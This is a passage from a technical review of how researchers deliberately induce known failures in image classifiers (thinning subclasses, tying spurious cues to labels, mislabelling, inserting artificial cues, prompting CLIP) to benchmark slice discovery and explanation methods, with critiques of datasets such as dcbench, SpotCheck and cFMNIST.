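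The other result comes from Zhang, Feng and colleagues, who ran Jain and colleagues' method on their own network. The task was to identify the two weakest of the five subclasses in each broad class. The method found 45 percent of them, while picking two at random would find 40 percent. It therefore did poorly when the only failures were ones the network already had, so such failures are less likely to explain the 80 percent. The comparison is loose, because the two tests were scored differently and the method looks for only one failure per class. Zhang, Feng and colleagues were also promoting their own method.

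Picking the worst subclass makes the answer key more likely to match the model's actual weakness. If the researchers had thinned dolphins instead, beavers might still have been the weakest subclass, and a method that reported beavers would have been marked wrong for a correct answer. This choice is therefore reasonable for testing whether a method finds *where* a model fails. To test whether it finds *why*, it would be better to thin a subclass that the model used to handle well, and to count the case only if that subclass becomes the weakest.

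Removing the same fraction of a subclass from each class doesn't produce equally strong failures. Jain and colleagues removed 75 percent of one subclass in each of the 20 broad classes, but the share of errors that fell on the thinned subclass varied between classes. They suggest that a network may need fewer examples to tell a beaver from a bear than to tell two kinds of tree apart.

A thinned subclass may also contain smaller groups with their own failures, as Plumb and colleagues worried in their COCO tests. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which introduces a newer slice discovery method, presents finding such groups as an advantage because each may need a different remedy. For example, a model may fail separately on young blond men and on blond men with rosy cheeks.

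### When thinning creates a spurious cue

No other class in CIFAR-100 contains beavers, so removing them affects only the aquatic mammals class. When other classes share the attribute that defines the variant, thinning out the variant can make that attribute a spurious cue for the class. Jain and colleagues also trained a network to tell old faces from young ones in CelebA, after thinning out old women and young men. Women were then common among the young faces and rare among the old ones, so gender became a spurious cue for age.

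| Group | Training photographs | Accuracy on test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Old men | 24,812 | 90.4% |
| Young women | 24,812 | 91.5% |
| Old women | 6,203 | 54.2% |
| Young men | 6,203 | 56.8% |

The network seems to have relied heavily on gender, since judging age by gender alone would be right on 80 percent of the training photographs. A shortage of examples can hardly explain the failure, because there were 6,203 old women, over 100 times the number of beavers in the CIFAR-100 test. Old women also made up 20 percent of the old faces, twice the largest share in Eyuboglu and colleagues' recipe.

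The researchers also tried counting each photograph of an old woman or young man twice in the loss. Accuracy rose to only 56.9 percent for old women and 60.0 percent for young men. It would probably have risen more if these groups' small share of the loss were the main problem. The network already fitted nearly all of its training photographs, so there were few training errors for the extra weight to correct.

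Jain and colleagues' method found this failure too. Old women and young men made up 33 percent of the data but 89 percent of the photographs the method flagged as likely errors. The accuracies in the table imply that these groups accounted for roughly 71 percent of the network's actual errors, so the linear classifier had picked out the planted failure and left out many unrelated mistakes. The researchers trained it on held-out data with equal numbers of all four groups, which made its task easier. When they gave the held-out data the same four-to-one imbalance as the training data, the method still identified gender.

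In an earlier experiment, described in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) wanted to find "unknown unknowns", errors that a model makes with high confidence. They divided 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs equally between training and testing. From the training half, they removed black cats and all dogs that were not black, so a model could separate the two classes perfectly by colour.

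The researchers took the test photographs that the model had confidently labelled as cats and grouped them by visual similarity and the model's confidence. Their search algorithm repeatedly picked a group, drew a photograph from it and obtained its true label. It favoured groups where it had already found errors, but also sampled groups it had rarely checked. It could check up to 20 percent of the photographs.

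One group contained white chihuahuas, another brown dogs and another white cats. The algorithm sampled the white cats less often than the two groups of dogs. This was correct, because the training data included white cats and the model made few errors on them. The researchers also altered collections of text. In one, they removed subgroups of negative sentences from film reviews and searched for negative sentences that the model classified as positive.

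The cat and dog experiment has two correct explanations. The model fails on white dogs because the training data contained none, and because colour perfectly predicted the label. These both describe the same training data, so an answer key should accept either. The X-ray experiment by Liu and colleagues may have a similar ambiguity. They made side views rare among X-rays of enlarged hearts. If side views remained common among the other X-rays, the angle became a cue that the heart was normal.

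### Removing every example

Removing every example of a variant doesn't guarantee that a model will fail on it, because the model may still get the variant right using what it learned from other examples. Thinning out the variant lets researchers vary the strength of the failure, as Jain and colleagues did, and is closer to most real collections, where a rare disease appears occasionally.

The choice between removing a variant and thinning it out also affects which explanation methods researchers can test. If no beavers remain, a method that ranks influential training examples can at best list the squirrels that misled the model, and the user has to work out what is missing. Complete removal is also difficult if the network was pre-trained on other data, because removing the beavers from CIFAR-100 doesn't remove what the network learned about beavers from ImageNet.

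Whether a model can handle the gap depends on what is missing. The missing variant may be a new combination of familiar features, such as a white dog when the training data include white cats and black dogs, or it may have a feature that appears nowhere else, such as a beaver's tail. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, separated the two cases by including every feature value in at least one training combination. Otherwise, a test of a new combination would have been a test of an unseen value.

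In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied when networks can handle new combinations of features. They arranged the values of two features, such as colour and shape, in an n × n grid. They trained networks on k combinations for each value and tested them on the rest. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, the networks were trained on 8 of the 16 combinations.

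They proved that k = 2 is enough for perfect accuracy on all unseen combinations if the network represents each combination as the sum of a part for one feature and a part for the other. Cats and dogs show why such sums help. If u stands for the network's internal representation, then

u(white dog) = u(white cat) + u(black dog) − u(black cat)

A network that has seen the three combinations on the right has enough information to represent the fourth. Lakkaraju and colleagues' training data also lacked black cats, so this calculation was impossible. The data did not show whether the label depended on the colour or the animal.

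Networks don't always form such sums. Uselis and colleagues found that theirs did so only when the training data covered many values and combinations. With little variety, the networks relied on spurious features, and more images of the same combinations didn't help. The conditions were favourable, since they trained the networks to name both features and chose the best version of each by its test-set score. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* likewise found that the number of distinct combinations mattered more than the amount of data. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) notes that general-purpose vision networks usually have limited ability to handle new combinations.

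The slices in SpotCheck are also combinations of familiar features. Leaving out one combination in 32 still leaves every colour, texture and object in many other combinations, so a model may well classify the missing one correctly. A missing combination is more likely to cause a failure if researchers also remove many related ones, as happened with the cats and dogs.

If the missing variant has features of its own, the model can't recognize it from familiar parts and has to classify it by its resemblance to other training images. In CIFAR-100, beavers resemble otters, which are in the same class, but also squirrels and possums, which are in other classes. A model that represents beavers as most similar to otters would classify them correctly without any beavers in its training data. Researchers who want complete removal to cause a failure should therefore choose a variant that looks more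 like another class than like its own.

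## Tying a cue to the label, or mislabelling a variant

Tying a cue to the label or mislabelling a variant teaches the model something misleading, whereas training it on too few beavers keeps it from learning what beavers look like. Of the 1,235 test cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, 706 have an attribute correlated with the label and 327 have wrong labels.

### Subsampling until an attribute goes with the label

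To tie a cue to a label, researchers need a base dataset that records both for every example. They leave the images unchanged and discard examples until the cue and label correlate with a chosen strength α, which Eyuboglu and colleagues set between 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose the finished dataset should have n images, of which a share μ₁ have the label and a share μ₂ have the cue. If a images have both, the correlation is

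α = (a/n − μ₁μ₂) / √(μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂(1 − μ₂))

The top of the fraction is how much more often the label and the cue occur together than they would by chance. Solving for a gives the first of the four counts, and subtraction gives the rest:

- label and cue: a = n × [μ₁μ₂ + α√(μ₁(1 − μ₁) μ₂(1 − μ₂))]
- label without cue: b = μ₁n − a
- cue without label: c = μ₂n − a
- neither: d = n − a − b − c

In one of Eyuboglu and colleagues' test cases, the label is blond hair and the cue is smiling. If half the people in 1,000 photographs are blond, half are smiling, and α = 0.6, the square root is 0.25. The number of photographs showing someone both blond and smiling is therefore a = 1,000 × (0.25 + 0.6 × 0.25) = 400.

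| | Smiling | Not smiling |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 400 | 100 |
| Not blond | 100 | 400 |

The square root is easy to leave out by mistake. Without it, a would be about 288 and the correlation only 0.15.

When the label and the cue each appear in half of the images, each large cell holds (1 + α)/4 of the data and each small cell holds (1 − α)/4. *Re-sampling with correlation* (2025), a blog post on replicating an interpretability experiment, derives the same fractions.

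| α | Each large cell, of 1,000 | Each small cell, of 1,000 | Small cell's share of its class | Accuracy from the cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 200 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 400 | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 450 | 50 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 475 | 25 | 5% | 95% |

The small cells contain the blond people who aren't smiling and the smiling people who aren't blond. The cue points to the wrong label in these images, and Eyuboglu and colleagues treat them as the slice on which the model should fail. Tying a cue to a label therefore also makes two variants rare. But α must reach 0.8 before they are as rare as in the rare-slice recipe, where a variant makes up at most 10 percent of its class. At lower values, scarcity alone is a less likely cause of failure, as with the old women and young men in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where α was 0.6.

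The recipe can fail for lack of suitable images. If the base dataset has only 60 photographs of blond people who aren't smiling, a dataset with α = 0.6 can have at most 600 images. The method in *Re-sampling with correlation* avoids this limit by drawing with replacement, so the same photograph can appear several times. It still needs at least one photograph in each cell, and a network may memorise a few photographs that are repeated often.

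The shares of images with the label and with the cue also limit how strongly the two can be correlated. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest that researchers could keep the shares found in the base dataset. If half of the people are blond but only 10 percent wear hats, the correlation can't exceed 0.33, even if everyone with a hat is blond. For α = 0.6, the formula would give 140 blond people with hats for every 100 people with hats, which is impossible. Researchers would first have to discard many of the photographs without hats.

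The balanced recipe always produces one small cell per class, but in real data the number can vary. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, 2023) presented a slice discovery method that looks for groups in which a correlation doesn't hold, and tested it on data where a class had several such groups or none.

### Why a model relies on the cue

Smiling predicts blond hair correctly in 80 percent of the photographs in the example, while hair colour is always right. So it isn't obvious why a model would use smiling at all. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a mathematical explanation for linear networks, the simplest kind. They split the network's output into features that it learns at different speeds. After training for a time t, the error that remains on feature i is

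(error at the start) × e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is larger for features that belong to larger clusters of training examples. If most examples contain the cue in its usual place, the network learns the cue first.

Speed would matter little if the network eventually gave every feature its due. But Lim and colleagues also show that larger clusters keep more influence after training. In a simple case, where the clusters' average examples point in perpendicular directions and each has length 1, a cluster with a share π of the data gets the weight

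w = π / (σ² + π)

where σ² measures how much the examples vary within clusters. With σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 47.5 percent of the data gets a weight of 0.49, and a cluster with 2.5 percent gets 0.05. With σ² = 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, so the small cluster counts for almost as much as the large one. The counterexamples therefore have little influence when examples vary a lot, as photographs do. This also fits with the finding that networks can get nearly all the counterexamples right in training and still fail on new ones.

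The proofs cover only linear networks and rather idealised data, though Lim and colleagues report similar patterns in more complex networks, including a ResNet-18. Several of their datasets have correlations above Eyuboglu and colleagues' range. In Patched-MNIST, for instance, 95 percent of the handwritten digits from 0 to 4 have a small patch in the corner, but only 5 percent of the digits from 5 to 9 do, which corresponds to α = 0.9. *SpurAudio* (2026), a test of audio classifiers that learn from very few examples, also found that accuracy fell further as background sounds became more closely tied to the classes.

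A model that relies on a cue makes two kinds of error. If it uses smiling as a cue for blond hair, it tends to miss blond people who don't smile and to call smiling people blond when they aren't. Removing beavers, by contrast, mainly causes errors on beavers. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious cues in text classifiers, tests for the second kind of cue error. It takes texts that contain a cue but don't have the label the cue suggests, and checks whether the model predicts that label more often on them than on texts without the cue. However, it runs this test on the training data, where a model that has memorised the counterexamples could appear not to use the cue.

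The model also has to detect smiles to rely on them, so its internal activity should contain information about smiling. Eyuboglu and colleagues give this reason for why the classifier's own representations, which were generally much worse than CLIP's for finding failures, had a much smaller disadvantage when the failure came from a correlated attribute.

### Giving a variant wrong labels

Researchers can also keep every example of a variant in the training data but mislabel some of them. Eyuboglu and colleagues choose a subclass, such as barns among buildings, and give each example a wrong label with a probability between 0.01 and 0.3. They note that in practice such errors can occur when annotators disagree about where a class ends, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or when an automatic labelling rule works only on images from one type of scanner. Annotators may also not know the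 subject, for instance when people from one country label another country's street signs.

It takes a lot of wrong labels to make the wrong answer the best one to learn. Suppose a share α of the barns has the label "not a building", and the model gives barns a probability q of being buildings. With the usual loss for classifiers, its average loss on barns is

−(1 − α) log q − α log(1 − q)

This is smallest at q = 1 − α. With 30 percent wrong labels, the best q is 0.7, so a model that reaches it still predicts "building" for every barn. The best q gives the wrong prediction only when more than half of the labels are wrong.

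Lower rates can still cause errors, because networks often fit individual wrong labels. A model that copied the label of the most similar training image would get about 30 percent of new barns wrong at α = 0.3, but only about 1 percent at α = 0.01. If accuracy drops by the required ten points with only 1 percent wrong labels, the model would probably have done poorly on the variant even with correct labels, so "bad labels" would be a poor explanation.

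For SpotCheck's drawn scenes, Plumb and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 on data in which every image in the chosen slice had the wrong label. They chose this method because it was the most reliable one they tried. They also used it for COCO photographs, where it didn't always work.

They also mislabelled the slice in the validation set but kept the test labels correct. If 30 percent of the slice's test labels were wrong too, a model that recognises every image correctly would appear to be only 70 percent accurate on that slice, and researchers would record a failure that doesn't exist.

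A model trained on fully wrong labels for a slice has to recognise that slice to make the planted error. In SpotCheck, for example, the model learns to detect squares "unless the square is orange and striped and the background is speckled". A model that has seen only a few beavers, by contrast, fails because it can't recognise them reliably. An explanation method that reads the model's internal activity might therefore find the SpotCheck failure more easily than a failure caused by too few examples.

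Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that a real slice is unlikely to have only wrong labels, and they leave open whether failures planted this way differ from natural ones. There is good reason to think they do. SpotCheck's experiments can still show which features make a slice harder to find, but their success rates may not hold for failures with other causes.

### Inserting an artificial cue

Subsampling works only for annotated attributes, and only if the base dataset already contains counterexamples. Researchers can avoid both limits by adding the cue themselves. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured square in the lower right corner of some dog photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The more dog photographs had the square, the worse the model did on dogs without it and on ships with it.

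In that experiment, the square appeared only on dogs, so it always indicated a dog, even if few dogs had it. Changing the number of dogs with the square therefore changes how often the model can use the cue, but not how reliable the cue is.

A newer dataset, cFMNIST, instead puts a cue in every image and changes how often it matches the class. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built it as follows:

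1. They took pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, and separated each item from its black background by keeping the pixels above a brightness threshold.
2. They resized and rotated the item at random, and placed it at a random position on a CIFAR-10 photograph. The model's task is to classify the item.
3. They added one of three cues: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a tint over the whole image, or a background photograph from a particular CIFAR-10 class.
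4. They made the cue match the item's class with probability p, set to 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. For comparison, they also made a version without any such cue.
5. For each combination, they made 20,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and two test sets of 5,000. In one test set the cue matches as often as in training. In the other it matches 10 percent of the time, which is chance level with ten classes.

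The probability p isn't the same as the correlation α. If all cues are equally common and the mismatches are spread evenly, the correlation between having a given class and having its cue is (10p − 1)/9. With about 2,000 training images per class, this gives:

| Probability that the cue matches | Correlation | Counterexamples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 100 |

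As p increased, an ordinary ResNet-18 did better on the test set with matching cues and worse on the one with random cues. The drop was largest for the square and the tint. Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the model on images with only the clothing and on images with only the cue. With the square, it did better on the cue alone than on the clothing alone, even at p = 0.5. With the tint and the backgrounds, it did so mainly at high values of p. Cues that are equally correlated with the label can affect a model very differently, perhaps because a square always in the same corner is so easy to detect.

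Researchers also use this design for graphs and audio. *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) uses sets of 18,000 graphs, each with one part that determines the label and another that only tends to go with it. The second part matches the label with a strength of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 in training and is independent of it in testing. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) plants five correlations in audio data, one involving the sound of wind.

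### Using explanations to train the model

Dembinsky and colleagues made cFMNIST to test explanation-guided learning, in which developers use explanations to steer a model during training. The hope is that a model will stop using the cue if its heatmaps have to highlight the clothing. The training procedure adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × guidance loss

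They compared four kinds of guidance, all based on a mask that marks the item of clothing:

- *Invariance* penalises heatmap scores outside the mask.
- *Alignment* rewards heatmaps that resemble the mask.
- *Sufficiency* also trains the model to classify images in which only the clothing is visible.
- *Uncertainty* trains the model not to favour any class when the clothing is hidden.

Invariance and alignment penalise the heatmap, while sufficiency and uncertainty change the model's input images. The heatmap penalties raised the share of heatmap scores on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random cues by at most 1.6 points. Uncertainty rarely helped, but sufficiency raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and changed the heatmaps less than the penalties did. Sufficiency worked best for the square and for strongly correlated backgrounds,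 which masking can remove. It helped less with the tint, which also covers the clothing.

These gains may be slightly too high, because for each kind of guidance Dembinsky and colleagues picked the λ with the best accuracy on the random-cue test set and then reported that same accuracy. The 1.6-point gain from the heatmap penalties therefore looks even less impressive.

They also checked whether the heatmaps matched what the models used, by altering the highest-scored parts of an image first, then the lowest-scored first, and comparing how soon the prediction changed. The results were mixed. With the square at p = 0.95, combining all four kinds of guidance improved accuracy with random cues, made the model rely more on the clothing and moved the heatmaps towards it, but the heatmaps matched the model's behaviour less well than before. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had changed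 the heatmaps more than it changed the model. This seems plausible, although tests that alter parts of an image have known flaws.

The mask shows what the model *should* use. Penalising heatmaps can move them onto the clothing without removing the failure, so a heatmap's overlap with the object does not show that the model has stopped using the cue. Testing the model on images that contain only the cue is a more direct check.

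### Comparing the ways to plant a failure

| Method | Correct explanation | What researchers control | Main weakness in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or thin out a variant | The training data has too few examples of it | Number of examples left | Complete absence is less common than rarity |
| Subsample to tie an attribute to the label | The model relies on the attribute | Strength of the correlation | Real correlations are often less tidy |
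| Mislabel a variant | The variant's labels are wrong | Share of wrong labels | Fully wrong labels are unlikely |
| Insert an artificial cue | The model relies on the inserted cue | The cue's look, position and strength | The cue may be unusually easy to detect |

Eyuboglu and colleagues' survey of reported failures gives a rough idea of which causes matter in practice. Seven of its 13 entries involve a correlated attribute, such as surgical ink around suspected melanomas, or mascara in iris photographs used to predict gender. Five involve rare slices. Only one involves wrong labels, and for that one the survey cites no measured failure, only an inference that a model may fail. Published cases aren't a representative sample, though, and a cue like surgical ink is more interesting to report than a batch of wrong labels.

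Inserted cues give the most control. Researchers can add the same square to any image or remove it, which leaves little doubt about what changed the prediction. Subsampled photographs look more natural, but the chosen attribute may be correlated with others. For example, smiling people in the base dataset might wear more make-up. Artificial cues can be realistic too, since a coloured square resembles the ink and stamps in medical images fairly well.

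Generated photographs offer a compromise. In one part of Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues tied each of four dog breeds to its own background in 97 percent of the images in one training set and 87 percent in another. The remaining images of all four breeds shared a single background. In the test images, each breed appeared only against a background that the training data had not paired with it. In another part, they tied two breeds to two backgrounds as a group, for example bulldogs and dachshunds to desert and jungle. The background narrows the choice only to two breeds, so "the model associates jungle with bulldogs" would be an incomplete explanation.

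Any of these causes can produce the same failure. A model may fail on white dogs because it saw too few of them, because most white animals in its training data were cats, or because annotators had labelled white dogs as cats. A slice discovery method that reports "white dogs" would count as correct in all three cases. But the fix would be to collect more photographs of white dogs in the first case, break the link between colour and label in the second, and correct the labels in the third. To test whether a method can distinguish these causes, researchers would need to create the same failing slice in each of the three ways and check whether the explanation changes.

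## Checking that the model fails where intended

Altering the training data changes which rules a model can learn, but several rules often fit the same data equally well, as colour and shape did in Lakkaraju and colleagues' cat and dog data. The rule a model learns then depends partly on things the researchers don't choose, such as its random starting values.

Researchers have to measure whether each model has the planted failure. If they skip this check and only 70 of 100 models have it, an explanation method that reports every real failure would score 70 percent and look worse than it is. A method that reports any visually distinctive group, whether or not the model fails on it, could get credit for the other 30 models.

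### Induction rates in drawn scenes

Plumb and colleagues compared four ways of planting failures in SpotCheck's drawn scenes, where the model has to tell whether an image contains a square. They used 50 configurations, each with its own dataset and set of slices, and counted an attempt as successful only if the model learned all the intended failures.

| Treatment of the slice in the training data | Successful attempts, of 50 |
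|---|---|
| Every image removed | 0 |
| 30% wrong labels | 5 |
| 50% wrong labels | 36 |
| 100% wrong labels | 50 |

The results for wrong labels are roughly as expected, since the wrong answer fits the labels better only when more than half of them are wrong. The five successes at 30 percent may come from networks that fitted individual wrong labels.

The highest rate that Eyuboglu and colleagues use is also 30 percent. Their networks may pick up wrong labels more easily because they were trained from scratch on photographs, whereas Plumb and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained network on simple drawings. Still, the low success rate is a good reason to check mislabelled cases carefully.

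Removal probably failed because SpotCheck's slices are new combinations of familiar parts. Most of the attributes that define a slice, such as the background and the text, also don't affect whether there is a square. A model that has learned what squares look like will therefore get the removed images right.

SpotCheck's result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing some examples of a variant that has features of its own. Beavers were such a variant in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where removing more beaver photographs shifted more of the errors onto that subclass.

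### Induction rates in photographs

Models trained on photographs don't always learn an intended failure, even when every training image in the chosen slice is mislabelled. Plumb and colleagues used this method to try to plant failures in 90 models trained on COCO, 30 each for detecting animals, vehicles and furniture, and 65 of the models learned all the intended failures.

Some slices were broad, such as zebras, and others were narrow, such as elephants with people. The researchers chose each type with equal probability.

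| Slices planted in the model | Models that learned all of them | Share of narrow slices among those learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 30 | 54% |
| 2 | 20 of 30 | 47% |
| 3 | 19 of 30 | 40% |

The figures in the second column are not very surprising. If a single slice works 87 percent of the time, two should both work about 75 percent of the time, and three should all work about 65 percent of the time. The actual figures are 67 and 63 percent.

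The last column is a problem for anyone who wants to know what makes failures hard to find. Plumb and colleagues chose the number and the narrowness of the slices independently so that they could measure the effect of each. But discarding the 25 unsuccessful models confounded the two factors, because the remaining models with three failures had a higher proportion of broad ones. Slice discovery methods find broad failures more easily, so a simple comparison would understate how much harder it is to find failures when a model has three.

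Plumb and colleagues conclude that models are less likely to learn narrow failures when researchers plant several at once. This may be true, but the evidence in the table is weak. The shares come from at most 30, 60 and 90 slices, so a decline from 54 to 40 percent could easily be due to chance.

A later experiment gives better evidence that narrow failures are harder to plant in general. The researchers took only kinds of object that had worked as broad slices, and combined each with the presence or absence of a second object. They planted one of these narrow slices in each of 60 models, and 48 worked. One likely reason is that the model has to detect both objects to make the planted error, and the second may be small or partly hidden.

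To separate the two factors, they built two further sets of models:

- To study the number of failures, they planted only broad slices that had worked on their own. This gave 22 models with one failure, 30 with two and 30 with three.
- To study narrowness, they planted a single failure in each model, and compared the 48 successful narrow slices with 22 broad ones.

Slice discovery methods generally did worse when there were more failures and when the failures were narrower. The effect of narrowness may be larger than it looks, because the 12 discarded slices could include those that would have been hardest to find. Discarding cases also changed the mix of tasks from that of the original 90. Of the 30 animal models, 25 remained, but only 21 of the vehicle models and 19 of the furniture models did.

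Planting worked much better in OpenImages, another collection of annotated photographs, where it succeeded in 48 of 49 cases. The model had to tell birds from other animals, and each slice was one kind of bird, such as chickens. All these slices were broad, with at least 1,000 images each, whereas a narrow slice in COCO could have as few as 100 training images.

### How large a gap should count

Before accepting a planted failure, researchers usually require that

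accuracy outside the slice − accuracy inside the slice > ε

Eyuboglu and colleagues set ε to 10 percentage points. For COCO, Plumb and colleagues required a gap of at least 20 points in recall, the share of images containing the object in which the model detects it. SpotCheck's models far exceeded such a threshold, with about 99 percent accuracy outside the planted slices and close to zero inside them.

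Some models will pass a ten-point threshold by chance, without having the intended failure. Suppose a model is right 80 percent of the time both inside and outside a slice, and the slice has 50 held-out images. The model will get 35 or fewer of them right about 6 percent of the time, which looks like a gap of ten points or more. These false positives matter most when planting rarely works. If 10 of 100 attempts produce a real failure, about 5 of the other 90 will pass the test anyway, so a third of the accepted cases will have no failure.

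SpotCheck's figures leave much less doubt, but even 99 percent accuracy outside the planted slices doesn't rule out another failure. A slice defined by seven attributes with two values each contains only about 0.8 percent of the images, so a model could get all of them wrong and still reach 99 percent. Because SpotCheck's generator records every attribute, researchers can check the model's accuracy on each combination. Eight such attributes have only 256 combinations.

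A gap also doesn't prove that the slice's description is right. Hohman and colleagues had reported in 2019 that an ImageNet model recognised tench, a kind of fish, partly by the hands holding them. This suggested that the model would fail on tench without people. Plumb and colleagues checked with 40 photographs of each of three kinds:

| Photographs | Recognised as tench |
|---|---|
| Tench with people holding them | 40 of 40 |
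| Tench in a net | 39 of 40 |
| Tench underwater | 35 of 40 |

The model's predictions depended little on the people in the photographs. Most of its errors were on underwater photographs, though by a margin of only a few images. A planted slice can also pass the acceptance test because of errors on a smaller group within it, which was a concern for Plumb and colleagues in their COCO tests.

Some planted failures in dcbench, a widely used benchmark, don't seem to be failures. Dcbench is the public version of Eyuboglu and colleagues' test cases, and has 520 cases with a correlated attribute, 248 with wrong labels and 118 with rare slices. Many cases list several slices, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* found that the model did better on some of these slices than its overall average. The model's accuracy on such a slice can't also be ten points lower than on the rest of the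 data, because its overall accuracy lies between the two.

One possible cause is that some classes are easier than others. In the same paper, a network trained on the full CelebA dataset to recognise blond hair correctly classified 98.2 percent of people without blond hair but only 76.4 percent of those with it. If a network like this used smiling as a cue for blond hair, it could do worse on smiling people without blond hair than on unsmiling ones, yet still be more accurate on the smiling group than it is overall. That failure would be missed, while almost any group of blond people would seem to be a failure. Researchers could avoid both mistakes by comparing each slice with the rest of its own class.

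The paper sensibly kept only the worst slice in each case, but even that slice may fall short of the ten-point gap. Scores that include all the listed slices are harder to trust, because a method gets credit for identifying groups on which the model does well.

### Failures that nobody planted

A model can have failures besides the planted one, and a method that correctly reports one of them is penalized for a false alarm. This is why Plumb and colleagues calculated false alarm rates for SpotCheck but not for COCO, where they could count only how many of the planted failures each method found.

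Eyuboglu and colleagues get around the problem by doing without a model. Besides their 1,235 cases with trained models, they built 1,603 in which a program makes up the predictions:

1. For each example, the program looks up the correct label and whether the example belongs to the slice.
2. It draws a predicted probability from one of four beta distributions, which produce numbers between 0 and 1. There is one distribution for each combination of label and slice membership.
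3. The researchers set these distributions so that predictions inside the slice are right 40 percent of the time. Outside it, they are right 75 percent of the time for photographs and 80 percent for medical data.

Errors outside the slice are random, so they are unlikely to share anything that a method could correctly report. The gap of 35 or 40 points is also well above the threshold for trained models. The search isn't trivial, though, because there are so many random errors that a slice with 5 percent of the photographs contains only about 11 percent of the errors.

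Slice discovery methods often scored higher on simulated predictions than on trained models. Eyuboglu and colleagues suggest this is because trained models have failures missing from the answer key, and because the failures planted in them are often weaker. It would be useful to know how much each contributes. If missing entries explain most of the difference, the methods are better than their scores on trained models suggest, but if weaker failures explain it, the lower scores are a reason to expect worse performance in real use.

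Simulation also changed the comparison between methods. DOMINO can represent photographs with CLIP or with BiT, a network that learned from images without captions. CLIP did better by 9 percentage points with simulated predictions, but there was no difference with trained models. A benchmark that used only simulated predictions would have overstated CLIP's advantage.

Many explanation methods can't use simulated predictions because no network produces them, so there is no internal activity to examine and no gradient for computing a heatmap. The program also has to look up whether an image belongs to the slice, so a method can't create a new image and get a prediction for it.

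### Planting an error at prediction time

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, plant an error in a real model without training it. They argue that planting errors through the training data takes a lot of computing and doesn't always produce the desired error. They instead use CLIP, which can classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions, so adding descriptions changes its decisions immediately.

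Suppose the task is to tell cars from trucks, and the planted failure is on red SUVs in forests. The classifier then works as follows:

1. It measures how similar the image is to "an image of a car" and to "an image of a truck".
2. It also compares the image with three extra descriptions: a red car, a car with a forest background, and an SUV.
3. It keeps only the lowest of these three similarities, which is high only if the image fits all three descriptions. A red sedan in a forest fits two of them, so its lowest similarity stays low.
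4. It now has three similarities: s₁ for "car", s₂ for "truck" and s₃ for the planted combination. It turns them into probabilities with the formula pₖ = e^(100sₖ) / (e^(100s₁) + e^(100s₂) + e^(100s₃)).
5. It adds the probability of the planted combination to that of "truck". If the sum is greater than the probability of "car", it answers "truck".

Here is an example with invented similarities:

| | Red SUV in a forest | Blue SUV in a forest |
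|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "car" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Similarity to "truck" | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Lowest similarity to the extra descriptions | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Probability of "car" | 11.8% | 93.6% |
| Probability of "truck" | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Probability of the planted combination | 87.6% | 1.7% |
| Answer | Truck | Car |

The factor of 100 makes the classifier very sensitive to small differences in similarity. The blue SUV doesn't match "a red car" well, and this is enough to restore the correct answer.

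Metzen and colleagues used such classifiers to test PromptAttack, their method for finding failures. They combined five colours, five backgrounds and four types of car into 100 groups, and planted an error on one group in each of 20 classifiers. PromptAttack uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate several pictures of every group. For each picture, it calculates 1 minus the classifier's probability for "car". It then ranks the groups by their median value, so that a few bad pictures make little difference. Ideally, the group with the planted error ranks first.

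With 16 or more pictures per group, the ranking was very close to ideal. Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than two later versions, which tended to let the car's colour leak into the background. Image quality mattered less than the model version. PromptAttack still worked well with only five generation steps, which made the pictures visibly worse.

This was a fairly easy test because PromptAttack's list of 100 groups was certain to include the right one, and its prompts for pictures used almost the same words that the researchers had used to plant the error. The result shows that the method can pick out a failure from a suitable list, but someone looking for an unknown failure has to write that list first.

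The planted error is easy to create and control, and the classifier can respond to new pictures, unlike simulated predictions. But CLIP may also make its own mistakes, such as labeling some vans as trucks. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that such errors would be a nuisance, so their approach reduces unplanned failures but doesn't eliminate them. It also can't test explanations that trace a failure to the training data, because the planted error doesn't come from that data.

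### Designing the network as well as the data

Accuracy doesn't reveal every mismatch between the answer key and the model. A model may give all the right answers while using only some of the features the researchers intended. This is a particular problem when testing heatmaps, because the answer key has to list the parts of the image that the model uses.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The researchers intended both objects in each image to count as relevant, and the network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images.

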